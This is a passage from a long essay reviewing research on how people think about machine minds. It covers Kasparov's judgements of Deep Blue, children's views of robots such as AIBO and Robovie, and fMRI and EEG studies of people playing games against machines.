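Kasparov won the match 4–2. In May 1997 he lost a rematch to an improved Deep Blue, 3.5–2.5, although his title was not at stake, as Chabris notes in *Brave New Chess World*.

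### Two errors or one?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares discuss Kasparov on If Anyone Builds It, the website for their 2025 book about the dangers of advanced AI. They regard anthropomorphism and mechanomorphism as two forms of the same mistaken assumption, that any mind that works must work like a human mind. People who anthropomorphise conclude that a system is humanlike because it works, while people who make the opposite error conclude that it can't work because it isn't humanlike.

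On their reading, Kasparov expected a machine to play like a human without intuition, and therefore badly. They compare this to expecting a robot arm to fail because it has no blood. Deep Blue also lacked the desire to win, which a human player needs to succeed.

This explains Kasparov's first reaction well. He had thought that only intuition could find such a move, so when Deep Blue played it, he sensed "a new kind of intelligence" in the machine. He kept his assumption about what the move required and completely changed his opinion of the machine.

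Yudkowsky and Soares speculate that the mistake has an evolutionary origin. They suggest that people still sort things into animals and everything else because human ancestors lived in a world that divided sharply that way. As evidence they cite the double dissociation between animals and other things in patients with brain damage, but that doesn't show that the division is inherited. The division between animals and objects also differs from the one between humanlike minds and mindless machines, since few people expect a wasp to think like a person, though it is plainly an animal.

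Kasparov may also have had a simpler reason for his opinion. He had played many computers, and they did tend to grab material and misjudge long-term plans. Anyone who learned about chess computers by beating them in the 1980s had good reason to think they played this way, but Kasparov wrongly assumed that they always would.

Other great players, with the same inherited cognition, reached different conclusions. Winter reports that in 1968 Bobby Fischer expected a computer to become champion eventually, since it couldn't be as hard as putting a man on the moon. In 1963, three grandmasters had discussed the question on Moscow television. Yuri Averbakh thought machines would eventually compete with grandmasters. Vasily Smyslov thought they would never play better than people, just as a mechanical composer could not rival human imagination. David Bronstein predicted separate championships. If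 people inherit a tendency to underestimate machines, it leaves plenty of room for disagreement. One chess player's misjudgement can illustrate Yudkowsky and Soares's diagnosis, but it can't show how common the mistake is or where it comes from.

Kasparov also changed his mind. Once he knew how Deep Blue had found the pawn sacrifice, he avoided positions that gave it anything concrete to calculate towards, and it played without a clear direction. When he changed the move order of a well-known opening, it couldn't find a good plan. His model of this alien opponent was accurate enough to help him win the match, but less reliable about the future. He thought he had "a few years left" and lost 15 months later. After that defeat, in *IBM Owes Mankind a Rematch*, he described the issue as whether artificial intelligence has to copy human thinking or whether we should judge it by its results. Robotics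 and Automation News' *Range against the machine* quotes him calling machine play a form of intelligence because it makes decisions. *Kasparov on machine intelligence* (Friedel, 2026) reports that by 2026 he was saying chess had turned out to be relatively easy for machines.

### Knowing it and using it

The claim that people represent synthetic beings inaccurately has to be checked against what those beings are actually like. For God, there is no agreed way to do this. Barrett and Keil showed that people's inferences about God are inconsistent with the beliefs they profess, but in principle the inferences could be right and the professed beliefs wrong. The invented beings are better tests because the researchers decided what was true of them. Deep Blue is better still because it existed and its engineers knew how it worked.

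Barrett and Keil raise a more radical possibility, that the theological idea of God may be something people can recite but can't think with. If that were true of our ideas about every mind unlike ours, the argument that people can't represent synthetic beings would be nearly right, because people could describe such a mind in words but would still represent it as human.

The experiments don't support anything that strong. Students who first spent ten minutes writing about questions such as whether God can be in two places at once made fewer errors in the memory test, so the idea had some effect. Those who read about Mog, Beebo and Swek made hardly any errors, though they may have been looking up the answers in the descriptions. Kasparov had no description of Deep Blue to consult at the board, so he had to work out for himself what it would do in positions that were new to both.

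The accuracy claim therefore holds for many of the inferences people make without checking them. The students who passed a quiz on Uncomp and then remembered it moving had the correct information but used a human model instead. More time is not enough to prevent this, as the students with printed stories showed. It seems to help more to know specifically how the other mind differs and to consider those differences when drawing a conclusion.

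## Robot dogs and humanoids: is there a new category of being?

The students who heard about Uncomp fell back on a human model. The learning claim is right if people can only ever treat a new kind of mind as a person, an animal or a tool. The psychologist Peter Kahn and his colleagues suspect that robots are already evidence against this claim. *The new ontological category hypothesis in human-robot interaction* (Kahn, Reichert and colleagues, 2011) suggested that robots with a personality may represent a new *ontological category*, a basic category of being like *animal* or *artefact*.

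Kahn's group uses colour to explain the idea that robots are a new category of being. Orange has something of red and something of yellow in it, but people see it as one colour, not a mixture. In a salad of red and green lettuce, anyone can pick out the two kinds of leaf. The hypothesis is that children see robots the way they see orange. The alternative is that robots are more like the salad, and children are just applying bits of what they know about living things and about machines.

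### A robot dog and a stuffed dog

AIBO was a robot dog made by Sony that could find a ball and kick it. In *Robotic Pets in the Lives of Preschool Children*, Kahn, Friedman and colleagues (2004) let 80 children play with AIBO and with a stuffed dog of roughly the same size. The youngest were not yet three and the oldest were just over six. An interviewer asked them questions as they played, such as whether each dog could die, feel happy or be a friend, and whether it was OK to hit it.

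On average, 66% of the children attributed mental states to AIBO and 64% to the stuffed dog. On friendship and similar questions, the figures were 76% for AIBO and 82% for the stuffed dog, and on moral standing they were 63% and 67%. Only a quarter of the children thought AIBO was alive, and a fifth thought the stuffed dog was. These answers give no more reason to call AIBO a new kind of being than to call a stuffed dog one.

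The children behaved very differently towards the two dogs, however. The researchers counted what they did:

| What the children did | With AIBO | With the stuffed dog |
|---|---|---|
| Showed affection | 294 times | 310 times |
| Explored it | 221 | 150 |
| Tried to get a response from it | 683 | 180 |
| Flinched or acted warily | 143 | 1 |
| Treated it roughly | 39 | 184 |
| Moved it about or spoke for it | 20 | 207 |

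Kahn and colleagues think this makes it unlikely that the children were just playing pretend with both dogs. They acted towards AIBO much as one would expect them to act towards a live dog. This reading is fair, but it suggests that the children put AIBO in the existing category *dog*. Some of the numbers also have more mundane explanations. AIBO walked by itself, so the children didn't have to make it walk, and children flinch from a jack-in-the-box without thinking it is any kind of being.

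According to *What do children make of robot dogs?* (Jarrett, 2009), Gail Melson and her colleagues had 72 children aged 7 to 15 spend 45 minutes with the robot dog AIBO and 45 minutes with a real dog, an Australian Shepherd. The children clearly saw the real dog as more alive, and they prodded AIBO and picked it up as if it were an object. But over 80% of them talked to AIBO and gave it commands as often as they did with the real dog. *Behaving as or behaving as if?* (Severson and Carlson, 2010) reports that only 21% of the children called AIBO alive, but 74% thought it could feel things, 83% thought they could be friends with it, and 90% were against destroying it.

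The last of these figures is less impressive than it looks. Kahn, Kanda and colleagues (2012) point out in *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now* that someone might object to destroying an expensive computer because it would be wasteful. They also describe an analysis of more than 3,000 messages that AIBO owners, presumably adults, posted online. Owners often attributed mental states to AIBO, and one wrote that "he's more of a person to me", but only 12% of the messages treated AIBO as having moral standing. Some owners may have believed it had moral standing without mentioning it, since nobody had asked them about morality and people chatting about their real dogs don't often bring up the dogs' rights either.

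### Robovie goes into the closet

Kahn and his colleagues wanted to ask sharper moral questions about a more sophisticated robot. They used Robovie, a humanoid with a head, two arms and wheels. Ninety children, 30 each aged 9, 12 and 15, met it one at a time for about 15 minutes. Robovie shook hands, talked about coral, complimented the child's shoes, wrongly calling them orange, and apologised for not seeing colours well. It asked for a hug, and 94% of the children gave it one.

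Robovie and the child then played "I Spy". During Robovie's turn to guess, an experimenter came in and told it to go into the closet because they didn't need it any more. Robovie protested that this was unfair. The experimenter said that Robovie was just a robot and that this didn't matter to it. Robovie answered that it did matter, that the remark hurt its feelings, and that it was scared of being alone in the dark. The experimenter put it in the closet anyway.

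Each child then had a 50-minute interview. These are some of the answers:

| Answer | Age 9 | Age 12 | Age 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robovie has feelings | 67% | 70% | 43% |
| Robovie can be my friend | 83% | 87% | 60% |
| It was not all right to put Robovie in the closet | 57% | 70% | 37% |
| A person can't own Robovie | 13% | 20% | 10% |
| Robovie should be paid if it teaches all day | 50% | 50% | 24% |
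| Robovie should be allowed to vote for president | 53% | 27% | 20% |

Every child thought it would be all right to put a broom in the closet, but 54% thought it would not be all right to put Robovie there, and 98% thought the same about a person. Under a stricter test, a child made a moral judgement only if they objected to what happened, said it would still be wrong in a country where people did it all the time, and gave a reason to do with fairness or welfare. By that test, 31% of the children made a moral judgement about Robovie, and 74% made one about a person.

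Most of the children thought Robovie was a friend with feelings, but also that people could own it and sell it, and that it should have neither wages nor a vote. This is rather like how they think of a dog, and unlike how they think of a person or a broom. Dogs have feelings and make good friends, but people buy and sell them and don't let them vote. The comparison fits less well for Robovie's protest about its turn at "I Spy", because 88% of the children agreed with the protest, and people don't think a dog is owed a turn in a game.

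The questions about ownership may also have been misleading. The interviewer asked whether a person *can* own or sell Robovie, and a child who said yes may only have meant that people do buy robots. The interviewer also asked whether it would be all right for aliens to sell Robovie if they came to an Earth with robots but no people. This time 63% said it would not, although only 11% had said that a person couldn't sell it. Children may judge aliens more strictly than people, but the gap is large enough to suggest that they denied Robovie rights less firmly than their earlier answers implied.

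The answers that best support the hypothesis came when the interviewer asked whether Robovie was a living being. Fourteen percent of the children said yes, 48% said no, and 38% wouldn't choose. One said, "he's half living, half not." But that 38% includes children who thought Robovie was partly each, which sounds more like the salad, and children who thought it fitted neither category, which sounds more like the orange.

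A person was secretly controlling Robovie, which robotics researchers call the *Wizard of Oz* technique. When the interviewer mentioned that another child had suspected this, 81% of the children disagreed. The technique let the researchers study how children might think of a robot more capable than any they could build, but it also means the children credited the robot with a good deal of its operator's social skill.

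### Blaming a robot for a lost prize

Kahn, Kanda and colleagues used Robovie again with 40 undergraduates in *Do people hold a humanoid robot morally accountable for the harm it causes?* (2012). Each student could win $20 in a scavenger hunt, but Robovie scored the hunt wrongly and denied them the prize. The University of Washington's *Robots fighting wars could be blamed for mistakes on the battlefield* (2012) reports that some students accused Robovie of lying or cheating, and 65% later said it was at least partly to blame.

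IEEE Spectrum's *Study Shows That Humans Attribute Moral Accountability to Robots* adds that the students placed Robovie's accountability somewhere between a person's and a machine's. This shows that adults don't treat such a robot simply as a tool, but not that they have a new category for it. Most people would also blame a six-year-old less than an adult and more than a vending machine, and they don't need a new category for children to do so. Someone who was unsure which of two existing categories to use, or was using a bit of both, would give an intermediate score too.

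### What would show a new category?

Severson and Carlson list five kinds of evidence that the hypothesis needs. Children must attribute to robots a combination of properties that crosses the old boundaries between categories, and they must really believe what they say. They should think a robot's abilities do the same job as a living creature's, but in a different way. Their view must last as they grow up. Finally, children who grow up with better robots should be more likely to hold this view than earlier generations were.

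Studies of AIBO and Robovie show that children cross the old category boundaries when they think about robots, but they would also do this if they were combining old categories rather than forming a new one.

Researchers disagree more about whether the children believe what they say. Herbert Clark, a psychologist who studies language, argues that people treat robots as they treat characters in a play. The audience gets caught up in King Lear's troubles without thinking that the actor has lost a kingdom. Kahn and colleagues reply that the children mostly stuck to their answers through a long interview, even when the interviewer challenged them. They also cite a study in which Severson asked children aged 7 and 10 whether they *had to pretend* that Pleo, a robot dinosaur, could feel. The children's answers revealed pretending about a stuffed dog, but not about Pleo. Severson and Carlson add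 that pretending usually gives a child creative control. She can decide that her stuffed dog is grumpy, whereas a robot comes with its own personality.

This is decent evidence that many children mean what they say, but that may matter less than Severson and Carlson think. *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots* (Datteri, 2025) discusses the view that two people who attribute the same mental states to a robot will predict the same behaviour, even if only one of them thinks the mental states are real. If that view is right, a child could have a separate category for robots while thinking their feelings are make-believe, just as people have a category for dragons. Sincere belief would be necessary for a new category of *real* beings, but the learning claim is about what people can represent.

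On functional similarity, Severson and Carlson cite a study in which five-year-olds thought people had brains and robots didn't. Seven- and eleven-year-olds thought a robot had a brain, but one unlike a human's. This looks more like learning about a new kind of thing than confusing two familiar ones.

The evidence on whether children keep this view as they grow up is mixed. Kahn and colleagues say that more than half of the 15-year-olds still thought of Robovie as a mental, social and partly moral being. That summary is generous, because only 43% of them thought it had feelings, and on the 14 moral questions they took Robovie's side an average of 5.6 times, compared with 8.6 for the younger children. The teenagers may have been coming to see Robovie as a machine, or they may have been at a sceptical age. The study included no adults, so we can't tell which.

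Festerling and Siraj (2021), in *Anthropomorphizing Technology*, argue that voice assistants such as Alexa could change how children think more than robot toys have. Children grow out of toys and rarely see adults talk to toys in earnest, but they see their parents talk to Alexa. A voice assistant also seems to be in several rooms at once and to have information from far beyond the device, so it is less like an animal or a person than AIBO was. Festerling and Siraj suggest that children who grow up with such systems may have a different idea of what is distinctively human. If so, comparing how "humanlike" these children and their parents find a machine could be misleading, because the word would mean something different to each generation. A generational comparison for chatbots that can hold a proper conversation will take longer, because a child born when ChatGPT came out, in November 2022,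 is not yet four.

### Plants, germs and ghosts

In *Extraordinary entities*, Weisman (2022) doubts that robots are as exceptional as the hypothesis implies. Young children have trouble deciding whether plants belong with animals or with objects. Viruses reproduce but do nothing on their own, and ghosts are dead by definition but still want things. People have lived with plants and spirits for much longer than with robots, so the line between animate and inanimate was never as clear as the hypothesis requires.

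If Weisman is right, robots have not caused an unprecedented change in human thought. But this doesn't help the learning claim, and may even hurt it, because people do eventually find places for awkward cases. Weisman gives an example of how they might do so. A small child thinks of food as something that goes in at one end and comes out at the other, and plants don't seem to take in food this way. When she later learns that food provides cells with fuel, she can see that plants and animals have something important in common, and she forms the category *living thing*. The category leads her to look for other things they share, such as reproduction.

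A category for robots could come about in the same way. Weisman distinguishes what kind of thing something is from which causes affect it. Gravity, illness, goals and friendships all affect a person. A robot falls over like any other object and seems to act on goals, but it doesn't get ill. Someone who notices that several machines share this unusual pattern of causes could group them and use the group to predict how the next machine will behave.

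She also suggests experiments that could show how far people have got in forming a new category for robots. People see badly in the dark, think badly when they are tired, and rarely adopt goals that will kill them. Someone who expects a robot to have these limits too is applying their model of humans, biology included, while someone who expects it to plan and remember without them can at least think of minds separately from bodies.

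Weisman's summary of earlier research may overstate how much people agree. She writes that, apart from very young children, people consistently regard robots as non-living machines. But fewer than half of the 9- to 15-year-olds who met Robovie said flatly that it wasn't living.

*Between living and nonliving* (Kim, Yi and Lee, 2019) tested younger children with no experience of such robots. Each of the 120 Korean children, aged three to five, watched four videos of Vex, a humanoid robot about half a metre tall. Vex moved in some videos and stood still in others. In some it answered a woman sensibly, with suitable facial expressions, and in others it produced nonsense syllables. After each video the children said whether Vex was alive and whether it ate, grew, breathed, felt and thought. They also said whether it was born or made.

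Three-year-olds tended to call every version of Vex alive. Five-year-olds were much more likely to call Vex alive if it responded sensibly, and over 70% of them said that the version that both moved and responded was alive. Yet most five-year-olds denied that the robots ate, grew or breathed. Five-year-olds were more likely to call Vex alive if they thought it had feelings or thoughts, and the odds were about four times higher for each of these that a child attributed to it. Kim and colleagues say that four-year-olds relied on movement, but the four-year-olds' answers did not differ reliably between the four versions.

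This is good evidence that by age five, children can separate having a mind from having a working body. It is weaker evidence for a new category. The interviewer offered only "alive" and "not alive", so a child who thought Vex was something else could not say so. Five-year-olds may also use "alive" to mean something like "able to answer back". The children always saw the most lifelike version last, and by then some may have guessed that the researchers wanted a different answer.

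### Seeing what a robot can do

All these studies compare robots with people, animals and objects. The philosopher Johanna Seibt and her colleagues think these comparisons lead researchers to misdescribe how people respond to robots. They argue that someone who is sociable with a robot is sometimes perceiving and responding to social abilities it actually has, rather than projecting imaginary human abilities onto it, as the usual account holds. They call this *sociomorphing*.

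In *Carving Up Participation*, Zebrowski and McGraw (2022) explain the idea with Seibt's example of people undressing in front of a dog without embarrassment. People have a fairly good idea of the dog's social abilities and adjust to them without thinking, treating it as neither a person nor an object. Zebrowski's own dog steals things and waves them about so that Zebrowski will chase her. Both know how the game works, and it would be odd to say that Zebrowski merely imagines that the dog can play it.

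If people do the same with robots, both the accuracy claim and the learning claim are doubtful, because people would be representing the robot partly as it is. But someone who started with a human model and corrected it would also feel free to undress in front of a dog, so the example can't show which process people use. One way to find out would be to make people judge robots quickly. The Christians who judged statements about God made more mistakes when theology conflicted with human intuition. If people understand a robot by correcting a human model, they should also make mistakes when hurried that treat it as human, whereas there is no reason to expect such mistakes if they perceive its abilities directly.

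Sociomorphing also requires that a dog or robot actually have the social abilities people respond to. People have had thousands of years to get to know dogs, and a dog's abilities are its own. The children who met Robovie responded to real social abilities, but these belonged to a hidden person operating the robot from the next room.

### Creepy robots

In 1970 the roboticist Masahiro Mori suggested that people like robots more as the robots look more human, up to a point. A robot that looks almost human unsettles them. Mori called this dip in liking the *uncanny valley*. If such a robot is unsettling because people can't decide whether it is a person or a thing, the feeling may be a sign that they have no category for it.

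The pattern is less tidy than Mori described. Fortunati (2021) found that people felt even robots that did not look very human were somewhat uncanny, though curiosity softened this feeling. People rated the robots' mental abilities low and their ability to feel emotions even lower.

Gray and Wegner (2012), in *Feeling robots and human zombies*, proposed that people are disturbed by the idea that a machine might feel. In one of their experiments, 45 people read about a very powerful computer. Some read that it could plan and act by itself, others that it could feel hunger, fear and other emotions, and the rest that it was like a normal computer apart from its power. The first version had agency and the second had experience, the two dimensions of mind. People found the computer with experience more unnerving than either of the others.

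Other explanations of the uncanny valley are about appearance. A robot's features may not match, as when it has realistic skin but glassy eyes. It may look ill or dead, and avoiding sick people and corpses would have protected our ancestors from infection. Or people may struggle to tell whether they are looking at a human. These explanations could be right about robots that people can see, but they can't explain the unease in Gray and Wegner's experiment, because the participants only read about the computer. Only about 15 people read each version, so the experiment needs repeating with more people.

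Even if the result holds, it is poor evidence that people lack a category for such machines. A person unnerved by a computer that feels hunger has to represent it as a computer that feels hunger. Gray and Wegner's explanation also requires that people have a definite category, *machine*, and expect its members to feel nothing. The description violates that expectation, much as a ghost violates the expectation that people have bodies. Machines with feelings also do not unnerve everyone. Most of the children thought that Robovie had feelings, and most were happy to be its friend.

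### Learning from experience with robots

The best evidence against the learning claim is a less famous finding that Severson and Carlson describe. Bernstein and Crowley (2008) compared children who had a lot of experience with robots to children who had little. The inexperienced children tended to think that a robot was alive and had a mind. The experienced children were less likely to think it was alive but more likely to think it was intelligent, and in a way unlike both people and animals.

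This isn't what we would expect if children could only move a robot between existing categories, since moving it from *animal* to *tool* should have made it seem less intelligent as well as less alive. However, the finding is only a correlation, and children who spend a lot of time with robots may differ in other ways, such as having parents who build them. It is also based on what children say, and the experiment with Uncomp showed that people don't always apply ideas they can state.

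Another limitation of the AIBO and Robovie studies is that each child met the robot for less than an hour. Smedegaard (2022), in *Novelty Knows No Boundaries*, argues that social robots are so new to people that understanding them requires revising basic categories. She thinks researchers should study this experience of newness for its own sake rather than dismiss it as noise. Her view fits the children who couldn't say whether Robovie was living, but it suggests that they were just starting to revise their categories. A child who calls a robot "half living" may be forming a new category or may not have one yet.

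The learning claim therefore looks doubtful, but nobody has refuted it. People can learn a separate visual category, as Pokémon players did, and children can think of something as having a mind but no living body, a combination that fits no animal they know. But the studies don't show children using a category of robots to predict correctly what an unfamiliar robot will do. A researcher could test this by letting children get to know one robot over several months and then asking them to predict what a quite different-looking robot will do. If they did better than children who had spent those months with a dog or a computer, and made fewer mistakes from treating the robot as human, it would be hard to maintain that they were only mixing old categories.

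## Machine opponents and an AI said to be conscious: brain recordings

What children say about a robot depends partly on how the interviewer asks and which answers she allows. Brain recordings avoid this problem, since few people can adjust their brain activity to suit an interviewer. They also seem to directly test the argument that social cognition can't represent synthetic beings. If the argument is right, the parts of the brain that people use to think about minds should respond to other people but not to a robot or a chatbot.

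### Where people think about minds

*Mentalising* means working out what another person believes, wants or intends. *The shaping of social perception by stimulus and knowledge cues* (Cross, Ramsey and colleagues, 2016) lists the brain regions that are consistently active when people do this: the medial prefrontal cortex (behind the middle of the forehead), the temporoparietal junction (TPJ, above and behind each ear), the temporal poles (at the front tips of the temporal lobes) and the precuneus.

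Much of the evidence comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks the changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. To find the mentalising regions in their participants, researchers often have them read stories in the scanner. *Re-imaging the intentional stance* (Abu-Akel, Apperly and colleagues, 2020) used stories about a character with a false belief and stories about, for example, a photograph of a scene that has since changed. Both kinds of story require readers to remember an outdated version of the world, but only the false-belief stories involve a mind. Both TPJs, the precuneus and the medial prefrontal cortex were more active during the false-belief stories.

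TPJ activity is good evidence that someone is thinking about a mind only if the region is rarely active for other reasons, and Abu-Akel and colleagues mention several. Part of the right TPJ seems to help redirect attention, and the left TPJ also handles differences in perspective that don't involve minds. The precuneus also has another role, contributing to memories of one's own life.

Suppose, for illustration, that a region is active in 80% of tasks that require mentalising and in 30% of tasks that don't. If we first consider a task equally likely to require mentalising or not, activity in the region raises the probability that it does from 50% to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.3), or about 73%. If the region is instead active in 60% of tasks that don't require mentalising, the probability rises only to about 57%. Inferring mentalising from activity therefore depends as much on how often the region is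 active in other tasks as on how often it is active in mentalising tasks.

Even when someone is mentalising, the scan doesn't show whose mind they are thinking about. A person playing against a computer might be thinking about its programmer, or wondering whether it has a strategy. Low TPJ activity also doesn't prove that a person has no representation of the machine, because other parts of the brain might represent it.

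### Playing a laptop, two robots and a man

Krach, Hegel and colleagues (2008), in *Can Machines Think?*, scanned 20 young men while they played a game against four opponents. Before the scan, each participant sat at a table facing all four. The first was an ordinary laptop, and the second was a pair of Lego arms that pressed a computer's keys. The third, BARTHOC Jr., was a robot that looked like a five-year-old child from the waist up and could move its face, arms and fingers. The fourth was a male research assistant.

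The game was a version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. If both cooperated, each got 20 points. If only one cooperated, the cooperator got 10 and the defector 20. If both defected, neither got anything.

With these payoffs, defecting never earned a player more points than cooperating, so this wasn't strictly a prisoner's dilemma. But Krach and colleagues told participants to beat their opponents as well as score highly, and only defecting could put a player ahead. Against an opponent who cooperates half the time, a player who always cooperates averages 15 points a game but falls 5 points further behind per game, while one who always defects averages only 10 but gains 5 on the opponent. Participants therefore had good reason to try to predict the opponent's next move.

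All four opponents' moves were random. None of the men realised this, and they defected in about 60% of games whichever opponent they thought they were playing. But the more human the opponent, the more they enjoyed the game and the more intelligent they thought the opponent was. They rated BARTHOC as competitive as the man, and more competitive than the laptop or the Lego arms. After the scan, some of them teased or congratulated the man and a few waved to BARTHOC, but nobody did anything similar with the laptop or the Lego arms.

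Activity in the right TPJ and the medial frontal cortex increased with the human-likeness of the opponent. It was lowest for the laptop, followed by the Lego arms, BARTHOC, and the man. No region showed the opposite pattern. Krach and colleagues conclude that people's tendency to build a model of another's mind increases linearly with how human the other seems.

The evidence for a straight line is weaker than it sounds. Even if the three machines had all produced the same activity and only the man had produced more, a straight line would account for 60% of the variation between the four averages. Krach and colleagues also tested for curves and found nothing significant, but a test with 20 people could easily miss one.

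The size of the active area also differed between opponents. Compared with pressing two buttons in turn, playing the laptop activated a patch of 664 voxels (the small cubes into which a scan divides the brain) on the right side of the brain. The patch was 1,123 voxels for the Lego arms, 1,206 for BARTHOC and 2,602 for the man. This looks like a modest rise among the machines and a big jump to the human, although the patch's size depends heavily on the statistical threshold.

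Even playing against the laptop produced more activity in and around the right TPJ than pressing two buttons in turn, but this doesn't necessarily mean that participants attributed a little mind to it. The button pressing required no strategy and had no winner, so the difference could come from almost anything involved in playing a game. The strongest activity for the laptop was also two to three centimetres above the spot that best tracked human-likeness.

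The comparison between opponents avoids this problem, but the men may have concentrated harder on the games they enjoyed more. Krach and colleagues also assumed how the opponents ranked in human-likeness, and asked participants to rate only the two robots on it.

### Is it being human that matters, or thinking?

In 2002 Gallagher and colleagues scanned people playing rock-paper-scissors against an opponent they believed was either a person or a computer following simple rules. According to Abu-Akel and colleagues, only the anterior paracingulate cortex, part of the medial prefrontal cortex, was more active when participants believed they were playing a person. *The role of social cognition in decision making* describes similar results from games in which people could cooperate with a partner or exploit them. In one study, the supposed person and the supposed computer played identically, so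 the difference in brain activity must have come from what participants believed.

Chaminade and colleagues (2012) also used rock-paper-scissors, but one opponent was a humanoid robot that participants believed had artificial intelligence. The TPJ responded more to a person than to the robot. Wykowska, Chaminade and Cheng (2016), in *Embodied artificial agents for understanding human social cognition*, report that a medial prefrontal area also responded more to the person than to the robot, and no more to the robot than to a random number generator. Abu-Akel and colleagues mention only the TPJ when they describe the comparison between person and robot.

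Wykowska and colleagues conclude that robots do not naturally lead people to take Dennett's intentional stance. If their account of the medial prefrontal area is right, it fits the argument about synthetic beings better than Krach's result does, because the supposedly intelligent robot had no more effect than a random number generator. *Going Beyond the “Synthetic Method”* adds that the hypothalamus, which it connects with social reward, was also less active when people thought they were playing the robot. Krach's participants enjoyed playing a person more, so some of the difference between people and machines may reflect reward rather than mentalising.

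Abu-Akel and colleagues noticed a more basic problem. Gallagher's study compared two opponents, a person who was trying to win and a computer that followed rules. They differed both in whether they were human and in whether they had intentions, and either difference could explain the result. The intentional stance is supposed to apply to any rational agent, whatever it is made of, so an experiment on it needs to separate these differences.

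They therefore told 24 students in Birmingham that they would play rock-paper-scissors against four opponents:

- a professional player trying to win
- a person following a fixed script
- an artificial intelligence that analysed the student's strategy
- a computer following a fixed script

Once again, every move was random. The researchers had the supposed humans occasionally fail to respond in time to make them convincing. None of the students expressed any doubt about who they were playing.

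Both TPJs, the precuneus, the right temporal pole and the anterior paracingulate cortex were more active when opponents were supposedly trying to win than when they followed a script. In the TPJs and the paracingulate cortex, this activity overlapped with activity for the false-belief stories. The increase was not detectably smaller for computer opponents than for human ones in any of these regions, though a study of 24 people could miss a moderate difference.

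Whether the opponent was human also affected brain activity, but in fewer regions. The right TPJ and the anterior paracingulate cortex were more active for human opponents than for computers. Abu-Akel and colleagues suggest that people automatically start thinking about a person's mind, even when the person is only reading from a script. Participants probably weren't simulating the other player's bodily movements instead, because they couldn't see their opponents move and the regions usually associated with such simulation showed no extra activity.

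The left frontal pole, at the front of the brain, was more active for the artificial intelligence and the scripted person than for the professional and the scripted computer. Other research links this region to ignoring distractions and tempting but wrong answers. Abu-Akel and colleagues propose that people by default treat humans as having intentions and computers as mechanical, and that overriding this default takes some effort. This is nearly the reverse of Reeves and Nass's view that people automatically treat computers as people. But Abu-Akel and colleagues proposed this explanation after seeing the result, and they acknowledge that the demands of the game might have caused the activity.

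Participants may also have tried harder against opponents who were trying to beat them, perhaps by remembering more of the previous moves. Their scores can't show whether they did, because nobody can play well or badly against random moves. Mentalising is the more likely explanation in the regions that also responded to the false-belief stories. In the precuneus and the temporal pole, memory may explain more of the activity, as Abu-Akel and colleagues suggest.

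*Distinct Neurocognitive Strategies for Comprehensions of Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Ge and Han, 2008) reports a contrary result. Ge and Han scanned people as they inferred how either a human or a computer had reasoned. Activity rose in the precuneus and fell in the lower part of the medial prefrontal cortex when the reasoner was human, but not when it was a computer. Ge and Han conclude that people use a distinct strategy to understand human intelligence. A defender of the argument about synthetic beings could interpret this difference as evidence of a missing category. But if the participants assumed that a computer follows fixed steps, the result might again reflect the difference between thinking and following rules.

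### Who is behind the eyes?

The four opponents in Krach's experiment looked different, while those in Abu-Akel's differed only in how they were described. Cross and colleagues tried to separate appearance from belief. They showed 23 people videos of an animated man and an animated robot making identical movements. They told the participants that some videos recorded a real person's movements and that a computer had generated the others. To make this believable, they showed them a ten-minute fake documentary about animation.

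No region responded more to the man than to the robot, and parts of the visual cortex responded more to the robot. When participants believed that a real person had made the movements, they found the movements smoother and more pleasant to watch, and activity was slightly higher in the precuneus and near regions that respond to faces. However, a brain scan tests thousands of places at once, so some will seem to respond by chance. None of the effects of belief on brain activity remained significant after correcting for this.

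Belief has a clearer effect on how people follow someone's gaze. People usually notice something faster if a face on the screen has just looked towards it. Wykowska and colleagues describe experiments in which this benefit was larger for a human face than for a robot's. The benefit for the robot's face rose to the human level when participants believed a person was controlling its eyes, and the benefit for the human face fell to the robot's level when they believed the face belonged to a mannequin.

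In *The influence of human agency beliefs on ascribing gaze-signalled communicative intent*, Hechler, Tidoni and colleagues (2025) tested whether such beliefs also affect what people think a gaze means. Participants helped an animated woman build a model out of blocks. She looked in three directions in turn, and they had to decide whether she was asking for a block or just looking around. Sometimes she made eye contact on the second look, and sometimes her first and third looks were at the same block. For half of the experiment, the researchers told participants that her eye movements came from recordings of people, and for the other half that an AI had generated them.

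The analysis included 125 people. The table shows how often they gave her a block:

| What she did | Believed human | Believed AI |
|---|---|---|
| Eye contact, same block twice | 97.3% | 98.3% |
| Eye contact, different blocks | 77.3% | 76.6% |
| No eye contact, same block twice | 61.4% | 59.9% |
| No eye contact, different blocks | 39.5% | 41.2% |

Eye contact made a big difference and belief made almost none. Hechler and colleagues emphasise that when the gaze was ambiguous, people gave a block more often if they thought they were dealing with a human. Their evidence is an interaction between belief, eye contact and repeated looks, but this interaction wasn't significant in either half of the experiment alone. The differences in the two ambiguous rows are only about one percentage point, and belief made no significant difference in any single row.

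People did expect the human-controlled woman to be easier and more enjoyable to deal with. Afterwards they rated the two about equally, but in a direct comparison they slightly preferred the human-controlled one. They thought she was more natural, though her behaviour was the same in both halves.

Hechler and colleagues suggest that participants may have taken the intentional stance without realising it, even when they believed that an AI was moving the woman's eyes. The task probably encouraged this, since the researchers told everyone that she sometimes needed a block. Participants therefore had to decide what she wanted whether or not they thought of her as a person. The result is hard to reconcile with the response claim, because participants read eye contact as a request almost exactly as often when they believed it came from an AI as when they believed it came from a human. It doesn't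 show whether they thought the AI really wanted anything.

### ChatGPT, AICA-2 and a stranger

No one in these experiments was told that a machine was conscious, but Peters, Ohlsen and colleagues (2026) told participants this in their study, *Altered neural processing of evaluative feedback from presumed conscious AI*. They used electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's voltages through electrodes on the scalp. EEG locates brain activity poorly but can time it to within a few thousandths of a second.

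The response to a single event is too small to pick out from the background activity, so researchers average many recordings that start at the same kind of event. Averaging reduces random background activity by a factor equal to the square root of the number of recordings, which is nearly eight for 60 recordings. The resulting average is called an *event-related potential*.

Peters and colleagues looked at two parts of this signal. The *early posterior negativity* (EPN) is a dip in voltage over the back of the head, which they measured between 270 and 370 milliseconds after the event. A deeper dip suggests the event drew more early attention. The *late positive potential* (LPP) is a rise in voltage, which they measured over the middle and back of the head between 400 and 1,000 milliseconds. It is associated with slower processing, such as judging how good or bad something is and what it means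 for oneself.

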